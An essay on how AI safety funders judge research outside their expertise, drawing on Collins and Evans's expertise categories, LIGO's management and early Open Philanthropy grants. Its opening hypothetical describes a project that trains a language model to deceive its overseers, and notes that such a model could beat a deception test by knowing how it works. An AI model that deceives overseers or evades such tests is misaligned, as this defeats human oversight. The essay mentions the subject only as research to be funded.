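# How philanthropic funders judge AI safety research outside their own expertise

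## Kinds of expertise and the people who fund AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which is the search for ways to make these systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend. AI companies do some of this work themselves, and a small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest. These funders depend on grantmakers, who investigate funding requests and recommend or decide grants. A grantmaker may know a lot about AI without having done any alignment research.

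Suppose a grantmaker with expertise in neither field has two alignment proposals and enough money for one. A mathematician wants to prove theorems about idealised reasoning agents, arguing that nobody can make a mind safe without a theory of how minds reason. A machine learning team wants to train a language model to deceive its overseers and then test ways to catch it. Each side can explain why it thinks the other's project won't help. The grantmaker can partly follow both explanations but can't check either, and still has to choose.

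Sociologists of science have terms that roughly fit funders who judge research outside their own expertise. Most come from Harry Collins, who spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, and his Cardiff University colleague Robert Evans. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they asked who should have a say in technical decisions, given that some people who know the subject lack the relevant degrees or job titles. They answered by sorting people according to what experience has taught them to do.

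### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. The standard example comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident contaminated the hill pastures and government scientists had to work out what sheep farmers should do with their flocks. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about the ecology of hill sheep and the behaviour of rainwater on the fells that was useful for limiting the damage, but the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers as full experts despite their lack of formal qualifications, and as ahead of the ministry's scientists in some respects. In alignment research, the contributory experts are the people who can prove the theorems or run the experiments.

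Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's technical talk without the ability to do the work. People gain it through long contact with the field's practitioners. Collins and Evans, both sociologists, give the example of a sociologist who studies physicists long enough to follow their arguments and hold an interesting conversation with them, but could not contribute to the physics. Outsiders with a strong enough reason do acquire this fluency. AIDS activists in San Francisco joined the scientific discussion of treatment trials only after learning the language of the relevant science.

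Collins and Evans drew a rule from the case of the Cumbrian farmers, who never learned the scientists' technical language. When two groups have to combine their knowledge, at least one must be fluent in the other's technical language, and only the fluent group can take responsibility for combining it. A grantmaker who lacks that fluency leaves the job to an adviser or to the applicant, who has an interest in the result.

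Referred expertise is expertise gained in one field and applied to another. The name comes from referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. Collins and Evans needed the category for the managers of very large science projects, including the physicists who ran the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Such managers cannot do the work of most of the specialists under them. If contributory and interactional expertise were the only kinds, the managers would know no more of the science than a visiting sociologist, which Collins and Evans thought absurd. They argue that the managers differ from the sociologist because they once did research in a related science and so know from experience what a contribution involves.

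Collins and Evans also warned against trusting this kind of expertise too far. They argued that scientists who comment on distant fields nearly always rely on tidied-up accounts of how the science went. Researchers at the centre of a dispute hear every objection from their rivals and are slow to feel certain, while scientists one step away hear about it through journals and conversation and make up their minds sooner. People who have to act on the science have little use for small doubts because their choices are mostly yes or no. Collins and Evans's first example is whether to fund cold fusion. Once someone has made such a choice, even the specialists can find it harder to maintain their remaining doubts. A physicist who moves into AI grantmaking may therefore bring real know-how about research or only an outsider's confidence, and the two are hard to tell apart in conversation.

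### Judging the science and judging the scientists

Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, refined the idea of referred expertise by dividing it into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is technical knowledge from one field applied in another. They make interactional expertise in the new field a condition, because a high-energy physicist who moves to gravitational-wave physics, for example, has to fit the knowledge to the new field's concepts. Referred discrimination is skill at judging scientists, learned in one field and used in another without technical understanding of the second, so it doesn't require interactional expertise there.

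Their example is a manager who is used to dealing with scientists in one specialty and then takes on another. The manager knows that scientists who champion an approach often insist stridently that rival ideas will not work and that their own is simple and ready to apply. A skilled manager knows when to discount such claims and when to accept them. This skill depends on knowing how researchers behave when they want something, not on knowing about lasers or detectors.

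Both kinds could apply to the two alignment proposals. A cryptographer who has learned enough machine learning might use technical referred expertise to see that a model could defeat the team's test for deception simply by knowing how the test works. A former head of a biology laboratory would be using referred discrimination if they noticed that the mathematician dismisses every rival programme in the same two sentences, and trusted the mathematician a little less as a result. The cryptographer may be wrong, but an alignment researcher could point to the mistake. The laboratory head's judgment is harder to correct because it does not concern the content of the proposal, and it will be badly wrong when an applicant's rivals really are mistaken. Collins and colleagues say that a skilled manager knows when not to discount, but they do not explain how. They offer the case as an illustration,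 without data on how often such managers are right.

Members of a field also judge technical claims by what they know of the colleagues who make them, an ability called domain-specific discrimination. When gravitational-wave physicists decided whose results to believe, they considered whether they had worked with the experimenters before and trusted their honesty. They also considered the experimenters' nationality, whether the experimenters had a history of failures, how they presented their results, whether they came from industry or a university, and the size and prestige of the university.

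Anyone can look up some cues about a researcher online. The cues that seem most informative, such as a past working partnership or inside information, come only from immersion in the field, so Collins and colleagues hold that only people with interactional expertise can have domain-specific discrimination. A funder can draw on insiders' judgment by asking them what they think of one another, but their answers will reflect their friendships and quarrels as well as their knowledge.

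A grantmaker who is neither fluent in the field nor practised at judging scientists has weaker tools. A little general knowledge is enough to reject claims by people who know even less. Collins and colleagues cite a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers. Such knowledge does not help a grantmaker choose between two competent proposals. Citation counts require no understanding of the field, but they are a poor guide to what will matter next, and they miss a good deal in alignment research, where some influential work has appeared as forum posts. Collins and colleagues think everyday impressions of whether an expert seems trustworthy are too unreliable to count as a technical contribution.

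### Why a funder's role is political and some of its decisions are technical

Collins and colleagues fit these categories into a larger scheme with a technical phase and a political phase. Both phases are part of a single decision, and neither has to come first. In the technical phase, people try to establish what is true about the world, and they qualify to take part through relevant expertise or experience. In the political phase, they settle preferences and priorities, and they qualify by having a stake in the outcome. A stakeholder can appoint a proxy, but an expert can delegate only to someone equally expert.

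In this scheme, funders belong to the political phase. Collins and colleagues group funders and philanthropists with enthusiasts and amateur data-collectors under the heading "resourcing", and label the activity "normal politics". All of these people may change the direction of research or help it succeed. The discussion of resourcing is limited to one row of a table and two sentences.

The choice of a cause seems to be mainly a question of values. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it concentrates on the worst risks from AI partly because companies have less commercial incentive to work on them. A funder who cared more about malaria, or about AI's effect on wages, could spend the money there without making a scientific error. But Open Philanthropy's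 choice also relied on a technical claim that could be right or wrong. In 2016 it estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years.

The phases are harder to separate for the two alignment proposals. A grantmaker who turns down the mathematician because the fund wants results within three years is stating a priority, but one who does so because the theorems, even if true, would have no bearing on real neural networks is making a claim about the world. Under Collins and colleagues' rule, only people with relevant expertise or experience have the standing to make that claim, and controlling the money doesn't give a grantmaker either one.

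They have categories for the funder and the technical judge, but they don't say how to classify someone who is both. They come closest in an aside about peer reviewers and committee members, whom they regard as mainly interactional experts who still clearly contribute to technical work. In a footnote, they set managers aside as "a more complicated case". A grantmaker who reads research proposals does much the same job as a peer reviewer. On the most sensible reading, then, a donor's choice of AI safety over malaria is resourcing, while a grantmaker's verdict that a proposal will not work is a technical contribution, and it is fair to ask what expertise supports that verdict.

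Applicants often cannot tell whether a funder turned them down because their research was weak or because it had other priorities. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those two fields is open about the second reason, expecting to keep "saying no to many proposals, even good ones" in order to favour the most important bets. Collins and colleagues hold that policy-makers may decline to follow expert advice but must not misrepresent it. A funder breaks the same rule if it tells an applicant that the research is weak when it actually prefers to fund something else.

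### The funders and who decides

The money comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, and it gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds itself. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is the largest new funder of 2026.

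Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their own totals. The sums below for Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic come from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the sums cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
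| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million | Grants recommended to donors or made from its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250 million | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | All rounds, which in 2026 also take in climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement |

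The bulletin's figures for 2026, including those for smaller funders, add up to about $1.8 billion with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* mentions a commitment of at least $1 billion over a year, but that sum must also cover medical research, jobs and other programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible for AI resilience.

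At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One of several legal entities, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, then formally awards the grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Tuna chairs the board and Moskovitz sits on it, so the main donors oversee the organisation even when they do not pick the grants. In a single decision in 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This was more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in all of 2025.

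Tallinn has the final say at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve outside evaluators estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant in 2025. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator, then made some final adjustments. Longview's donors also have the final say over most of what it recommends. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation, after which at least two staff members must find a grant exceptional before it goes to the donors with a written case for and against. Longview also runs a private discretionary fund, the *Frontier AI Fund*, from which its staff can make grants themselves.

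The Long-Term Future Fund was always much smaller. From 2017 onwards it made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, many to individuals and new projects. Its part-time managers, who mostly did the kind of work they funded themselves, decided on the grants. In 2026 they announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were closing the fund. They still control about $2.8 million of the remaining money. Much of that will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 on which several funders each choose which evaluators to defer to. Its organizers expect to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round.

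The remaining money, about $0.9 million, goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who has run an AI grantmaking programme and, before that, worked on AI in venture capital and finance. Collins and colleagues had in mind managers whose work with scientists taught them to judge people. They did not consider whether this skill carries over when someone has learned it by working with investors and charities.

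## The original case: physicists who managed LIGO

Barry Barish and Gary Sanders learned to judge scientists by doing science with them. Both were particle physicists, and neither had done research on gravitational waves when they took charge of LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, in 1994. Gravitational waves are slight ripples in space that come from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two long arms at right angles and comparing the arms' lengths, which a passing wave changes very slightly.

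### How two particle physicists came to run LIGO

The US National Science Foundation was to fund LIGO, a joint project of Caltech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a 1998 interview with Caltech Archives, Barish said the project had failed a technical review in the summer of 1992 and a review of its costs and organisation the following spring. He had seen many reviews in particle physics and thought these two were far harsher than any of the others. The foundation had not released any money for construction. The director, Rochus Vogt, lost his post in February 1994, and the head of Caltech's physics division asked Barish to take over.

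Barish was available because Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, a few months earlier. He and Sanders had been leading work on a $500 million detector for it. Barish knew a little about LIGO. In 1976 he had sat on the committee that considered whether Caltech should enter the field, and he later joined LIGO's oversight committee, where he saw parts of the technical review.

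Barish asked for a month to decide. The staff gave him a proposal from 1989 and kept most other documents in private filing cabinets. Vogt spent a great deal of time with him, but Barish learned little. He could quickly work out what the buildings and the vacuum system would cost, but not whether the design was sound or the people were any good. He had meant to accept only if he could see that the project would work, but he accepted because he could not prove to himself that it would fail.

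That month was the part of Barish's work at LIGO most like a grantmaker's job. He had a few weeks, a written proposal and a team that controlled what he saw, and his distinguished career in a neighbouring field was not enough for him to reach an answer. He later concluded that he had learned so little partly because there was little to learn. The 1994 design was the same as the 1989 design, although everyone involved had said the technology would have to evolve.

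Barish then recruited Sanders as project manager. At the Super Collider, Sanders had run a department of 100 people within a collaboration of more than 1,000. In Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders* (1998), he recalled that both men had thought LIGO would be easier to build than the Super Collider detector, although some of LIGO's measurements went closer to the limits of physics. They drew up a new cost estimate and schedule, changed parts of the design and passed another review in September 1994. Two months later Neal Lane, the foundation's director, made the case for LIGO to the governing board in person. People told Sanders that no director had ever done this for a single project.

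Barish gave two examples of technical decisions he made as a newcomer, the first of which was about lasers. LIGO's design used argon-ion gas lasers, which Barish compared to the vacuum tubes in old radios. He thought it obvious that LIGO should change to solid-state lasers, which drifted less and could be made more powerful. The change was expensive because mirror coatings suit one frequency of light, so new lasers meant new optics. Barish waited a while before forcing it through because the staff were suspicious of outsiders. This decision may have needed less expertise than it seems, since every other gravitational-wave project was already using solid-state lasers and an attentive outsider could have asked why LIGO was not.

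The control system was a harder problem. LIGO's mirrors hang from wires so that a passing wave can move them, and sensors and small magnets have to keep them aligned without adding disturbances of their own. The system needs 15 or 20 adjustments, and each one upsets others. Barish had once worked on a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator, and recognised the difficulty from there. One experienced operator knew that whenever he turned one knob he also had to turn another, but he could not write down how he did it. Nobody could do that with 20 knobs, so Barish replaced as much of LIGO's analogue circuitry as he could with digital circuits, which a computer could adjust.

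The cyclotron story is a good example of knowledge from one field helping in another, though it helped only because Barish also understood how LIGO's mirrors affected one another. But both stories are Barish's own, and he told them before anyone knew whether LIGO would work. He expected the late change to digital controls to cause trouble, and said he was still "very much scared" of the next two years.

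### Why the director's job looks impossible

In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) use interviews with two directors of large science projects to describe an apparent paradox. Such directors have to make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed research, and the scientists who do contribute have to accept and respect those decisions.

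Collins and Sanders argue that directors combine interactional expertise in the new field with referred expertise from the old one. In an appendix written with the cognitive scientist Jeff Shrager, they compare referred with contributory expertise. A contributory expert could design the digital circuits for LIGO's control system, for example, whereas Barish needed to see why the analogue circuits would fail and find people who could replace those circuits. He later told CERN Courier that LIGO already had plenty of people who understood physics and interferometers, and that the main challenge was to find expertise in the new technologies its sensitivity would depend on.

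Sanders had done the kind of job the paper explains, which gave him inside knowledge and a reason to conclude that people like him could do it well.

The paper does not settle how much each kind of expertise contributes. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, cite it for the view that interactional expertise is a principal resource of people who manage technical projects. They are unsure whether to call such managers interactional experts or contributory experts who use referred expertise, and they think the choice matters little. That is reasonable for LIGO, where Barish came to have both interactional and referred expertise, but the distinction matters more for a funder. A grantmaker who has done excellent research in another science but has spent little time among alignment researchers has referred expertise but lacks the interactional expertise that the directors also relied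 on.

The evidence is mixed on whether specialists accepted the new directors' decisions. About 20 of the original 30 or 40 members left LIGO, though nobody asked them to. Sanders thought the earlier conflict had worn them down and that they resented the newcomers. Some wanted senior roles he thought they were unsuited for. Others disliked giving up curiosity-driven work for a schedule. He admitted he had never quite understood how to run the project successfully and also make these people feel productive. A few senior scientists stayed, including Stanley Whitcomb, whom Sanders credited with holding the old and new teams together.

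So some of the agreement at LIGO in the late 1990s must have come about because people who disagreed had left. A funder can have the same effect on a whole field by paying some researchers and not others. If most of the researchers who remain respect the funder's judgment, that is only weak evidence that the judgment is good.

### The argument about noise

Bob Spero was one of those who left. He had worked on LIGO's prototype at Caltech, an interferometer with 40-metre arms, and he doubted that Barish knew enough from its results about noise in the full-size machine, whose arms were 4 kilometres long. Noise here means any fluctuation in the readings that does not come from a gravitational wave. In 2000, Collins took up Spero's case in a heated argument with Barish, saying that nobody could be confident about the big machines without more fundamental research on noise. Collins annotated the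 transcript for his book *Gravity's Shadow* (2004) but cut it for length, and he and Evans later printed part of it.

Barish began with the length of the arms. A gravitational wave changes every length by the same fraction, so it moves the mirrors of a 4,000-metre arm 100 times as far as those of a 40-metre arm. Physicists call this fraction the strain:

h = ΔL / L

Here L is the length of the arm and ΔL is the change in that length. If noise hides any movement smaller than a certain ΔL, an arm 100 times as long can detect a strain 100 times as small.

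Barish said that the prototype could already detect movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. A wave that moved the prototype's mirrors by only 10⁻²¹ metres would move LIGO's mirrors by 10⁻¹⁹ metres, so LIGO's greater length would be enough to reach its target of 10⁻²¹ even if it were no quieter than the prototype. Barish called the rest "engineering". He accepted that unknown sources might account for a factor of two in the prototype's noise, but nothing like a factor of 20.

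Collins saw that this could end the argument, because if LIGO only had to scale up the prototype, Spero's team had nothing important left to find. At this point in the transcript, he challenged his readers to work out what he should say next. He told them that anyone who couldn't had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they thought they had followed the physics.

Collins asked Barish whether the prototype had been "power-recycled" when it produced these results. Power recycling sends light that would otherwise escape back into the interferometer, so that more light circulates. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO needed power recycling if the extra length was enough.

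Barish's answer was shot noise, the random variation in the number of photons that arrive in a given time. For an average of N photons, the typical variation is √N, or 1/√N of the total, so four times as much light halves the relative noise. The bigger interferometer needed more light to keep shot noise low enough. Barish had now accepted that LIGO would run in a configuration the prototype's team had not fully explored.

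Collins pressed Barish on whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish. He agreed that power recycling could introduce noise that did not appear in the prototype's results, but said that this would be technical noise, not fundamental noise. Careful building and adjustment can reduce technical noise, while a fundamental source would limit the instrument however well people built and adjusted it. Barish called technical noise boring and said that the prototype's team had not been very good at dealing with it. When Collins replied that Vogt had reported unexpected noise whenever the configuration changed, Barish classed that as technical too.

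Barish did not say where he had learned each part of his case, but some of it can be traced. The calculation from length and the point about shot noise belong to the physics of interferometers. His training would have made them easy to follow, but he needed to know LIGO to apply them. His source field seems to have given him confidence that a well-organised team could find and remove technical noise. His low opinion of the prototype's team also seems to come from his experience running large experiments. In the terms Collins and colleagues introduced in 2016, his confidence about noise would be technical referred expertise, and his opinion of the team would be closer to referred discrimination.

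The argument depended on this imported knowledge. Both men accepted the calculation from length and agreed that new noise might appear. They disagreed about whether hard work would get rid of it, and no calculation in the transcript settles that. Spero knew the prototype firsthand, but a small university instrument may have been a poor guide to what a large engineering team could fix.

LIGO's later performance supports Barish on the main point, since no unknown fundamental source of noise made the target unreachable. The observatory reached its design sensitivity seven years after construction finished in 1999, according to The Tech (2025). But Sanders had promised the National Science Foundation this sensitivity by the end of 2001, so LIGO was about five years late. Barish had doubted from the start that the schedule left enough time, and the delay suggests that the boring work was much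 harder than the plan assumed. The first detection, in September 2015 (Caltech Archives, *Stanley E. Whitcomb Oral History Interview*, 2017), bears less directly on the argument of 2000 because LIGO had installed improved detectors by then.

### Four conditions that helped

Four conditions seem to have helped Barish and Sanders use their expertise at LIGO:

- Their old field and their new one were closely related.
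- They had years of daily contact with the specialists.
- They were responsible for the result.
- The instrument would eventually show whether their decisions had been right.

This list is an inference from the interviews and the transcript and does not come from Collins and Sanders. One success is not enough to show that any of the four was necessary, but they are specific things to look for in the AI safety funding cases.

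The two fields were close partly because particle physicists also build large instruments with vacuum systems, sensitive electronics and elaborate controls. There were also personal ties. Barish knew the two people who ran the 1993 review because they worked in his field. Sanders had known the National Science Foundation's programme officer for LIGO since the early 1970s, and so could believe his assurance that the foundation wanted the project to succeed. The gravitational-wave physicists at MIT were new to Barish, and he found them hard to read even though they were fellow physicists.

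Organising ability may transfer to unfamiliar fields better than technical judgment does. Shortly before joining LIGO, Sanders led a team of 25 that investigated the radiation experiments Los Alamos scientists had carried out on people during the Second World War. He said he knew nothing about biology, but the laboratory had given him doctors, physiologists and ethicists who did.

In his first month, in 1994, Barish could not tell whether the project was sound. By 2000 he could say at once how the prototype had been running and which kinds of noise worried him. Much of that change came from daily contact with the project. His position helped him learn, because a director can change how a secretive team works. A funder has less power to do so, and usually sees a project through its applications and reports.

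Collins thought the difference between himself and Barish was responsibility. In the passage from *Gravity's Shadow* that Collins and Evans quote, he says that he argued fairly well but that nothing depended on his opinion. Barish had to act on his own judgment and answer for it. Collins and colleagues add that, in many circumstances, people with only interactional expertise should not hold the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility.

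But responsibility can also distort judgment. A director who has already spent the money has a strong reason to call any remaining problem technical. Sanders compared a large project to a locomotive that nobody can stop once it is moving. Funders can withdraw more easily, but they lose less than a director when the research fails.

LIGO gave Barish and Sanders a clear test, since it would either reach its stated sensitivity or miss it. But the result came 12 years after they arrived, and it applied to the project as a whole. Nobody built a second LIGO with the old lasers, or one that waited for Spero's research, so there was no direct comparison for either decision. *Growing Pains*, a case study of the project's expansion, had left open how far LIGO's science was ready for routine methods. AI safety funders have no comparable test of whether a research agenda will make future systems safer.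 They can count papers and see whether experiments work, but an agenda can do well on both and still turn out to be irrelevant to safety.

### Two objections

Collins and Evans set out their categories at length in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), and two reviewers raised objections relevant to funders. The reviewer for American Scientist (2008) argued that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but fits less well when several compete. The example was litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to hear evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and statistical reanalysis of earlier studies. Knowing that interactional expertise exists did not help them decide which of these fields counted, or whom to trust within each.

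Collins and colleagues have since offered a partial reply. They call the choice of relevant fields "technical formulation" and treat it as a technical judgment in its own right, to be made by experts from the field concerned together with social scientists who understand how expertise works. They concede that neither the public nor scientists can always make this choice well. Government scientists, for example, overlooked what the Cumbrian farmers knew.

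The reply works best where people already roughly agree on what the field is. LIGO had a small version of the problem. When Barish classed the remaining noise as technical, he was also deciding that engineers could deal with it and that Spero's kind of research need not come first. He had the authority to do that, and everyone still wanted the same instrument to reach the same sensitivity. When a funder chooses between theorems about idealised agents and experiments on language models, the disagreement is deeper, because the applicants dispute which kind of research can make AI safe at all. A panel of experts from "the field concerned" cannot settle this unless someone has already decided which field that is. The objection therefore still applies to many of the choices that matter most to AI safety funders.

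The other objection is that Collins and Evans undervalue general scientific judgment. *Spot the physicist*, a 2008 review in Physics World, argued that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had learned to talk like a specialist, because the physicist would bring basic physics, mathematics and experience with instruments and data. The reviewer noted that Collins and Evans called this "referred expertise" but did not develop the idea.

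Barish's early decisions partly support the reviewer. He saw what was wrong with the lasers and the controls while still new to the subject, and a sociologist would probably have missed the comparison with the cyclotron. But in 1994 he could not determine whether LIGO would work using the same general judgment. Collins, who had never done research in physics, later found the gap in Barish's argument from length by asking how the prototype was running. He had Spero's doubts to guide him, but he also had to know enough to see why the configuration mattered.

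So a referee benefits from both kinds of knowledge. The reviewer's comparison also favors the outsider, since a physicist who referees physics is still close to their own field. Someone who comes to AI safety grantmaking from philosophy or finance may reason very well, but cannot assume that their experience will help them recognize where an experiment on a neural network is likely to go wrong.

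## Advisers with ties to the applicants: the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and OpenAI in 2017

Open Philanthropy made risks from AI a priority in March 2015, when hardly anyone worked on them full time. It was then a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Its staff knew how to compare charities but had little experience of machine learning, so they asked researchers their technical questions. Many of the researchers they could ask knew the applicants, and some were applicants themselves.

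### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI set aside about $6 million of this for an open competition, which was the field's first formal request for proposals and drew nearly 300 applicants.

Open Philanthropy followed the competition in case good proposals went unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes what followed in unusual detail. Howie Lempel, the program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher and technical adviser, and other staff looked at some of them. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and around May they told FLI to expect at least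 $1 million more. They also asked applicants, academic AI researchers and people already in AI safety which kinds of research seemed valuable.

In late June, Open Philanthropy's staff attended the meeting where a review panel decided the awards. They focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much Open Philanthropy contributed. Its grant of $1,186,000 was enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest, bringing the total to 37 projects.

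So the panel did most of the technical judging. Open Philanthropy only had to decide whether the next proposals down the list were worth about a million dollars, and it could do that if it trusted the panel and Amodei saw nothing badly wrong. Its staff did assess the panel, and were pleased that it had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established AI safety researchers. Judging a panel this way requires watching how experts behave, but little knowledge of their subject.

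The staff held some views about the science "with low confidence". They liked research on making an AI system's reasoning visible to people, keeping it reliable in unfamiliar situations, and getting it to recognise when it is unsure, as well as forecasting and early work on how AI systems might learn what people value. But they thought it was too soon to know which directions would matter, and the biggest risk they named was that none of the research would prove useful. Since they could not rank the different approaches, it was sensible to fund many of them.

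Some of their most useful work needed no knowledge of AI. Musk's money had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, so the competition could not spend its full budget if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money removed that problem. The staff also suggested that some applicants with short projects spread the work over a longer period, and many agreed.

### A disputed count and a missing subject

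Before the second round, FLI asked Open Philanthropy roughly how much it might give. To help it decide, FLI passed on an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. Lempel and his colleagues, who also had the proposals, thought they were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the poll had implied.

Outsiders can't check who was right because the rejected proposals are confidential. The reviewers may have been generous, or Amodei and the staff may have set a higher bar. FLI also had an incentive to present the proposals favourably, since a higher count might bring a larger grant. GiveWell acknowledged the tension between FLI's roles as a partner in choosing good research and an organisation asking for money. The staff could notice the discrepancy only because they had read the proposals with an adviser of their own instead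 of relying on the poll.

The other problem was that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the funded projects. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, was already among the most active areas of AI research and now underlies almost all leading systems. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that the application process was partly responsible. FLI had told finalists that a $250,000 project was much more likely to succeed than a $500,000 one, and that the odds improved again at $100,000. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds. The staff never got to ask them why, so it is only a guess that the process reduced the number of deep learning projects.

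They concluded from this that in future they should have people from the relevant academic field check the application process and the messages to applicants. That would help attract good proposals but leaves open how to judge them. The conclusion is also a little odd, because FLI's advice on budgets, which may have driven good people away, had come from the AI experts who reviewed the first round. Even people who know a subject well may not know how a busy professor will weigh a long application against a small grant.

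### Who knew whom

GiveWell also published a list of ties between Open Philanthropy's staff and the people in the competition. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Beckstead had also worked and was still a research associate. Five applicants had links with the institute too.

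Two proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a GiveWell analyst. His successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman. Two more proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee. One applicant was a long-time donor to GiveWell, and another was a friend of several staff and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

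GiveWell did not name this adviser or say whether they had given any advice about the competition. The role is awkward even if they gave none. Someone who advises a funder on AI learns what its staff find persuasive, and the staff come to trust that person's judgment. Both give the adviser an advantage when they later apply for money, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The winners included two projects from MIRI, so both of its proposals seem to have succeeded even though most applicants were turned down. Favouritism could explain that result, but so could the small size of the field, since few people had thought about the subject before 2015 and most of them knew one another. The panel's role is some reassurance, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not choose the winners. However, the staff did help decide how far down the list the funding would go, and a friend's proposal might have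 been near that cutoff.

Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000 in 2017, mainly to run a second call for technical proposals, and Beckstead investigated the grant. Dewey, who had helped FLI run the first competition, moved to Open Philanthropy, which says he investigated a later $100,000 grant to FLI.

### $30 million and a seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory, a little over a year old, when it asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for three years, with no restriction on how OpenAI spent it, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He and one other board member would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

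Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and little from the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that employed leading researchers, was advancing the state of the art and was trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted, a view "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

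When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, but Open Philanthropy thought wide distribution might be dangerous. By 2017, Open Philanthropy's staff no longer knew of any clear disagreements with OpenAI, but they expected new ones and thought the two organisations' different starting assumptions would make for useful discussions.

Two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in two sentences at the end of its explanation of the grant. Earlier there, it had counted "informal relationships" between the two staffs in the grant's favour because they would help communication.

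Karnofsky had no background in AI research. He had worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater before founding GiveWell in 2007, as Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) recounts. His training was in finding good uses for money, and he knew machine learning mainly from talking to people who worked in it. Outsiders gain interactional expertise through long contact of this kind, and sharing a house with two leading researchers must have helped him greatly. Open Philanthropy listed a better understanding of AI research among the benefits it expected from the grant. But Karnofsky's close contact with researchers also gave him personal reasons to think well of OpenAI.

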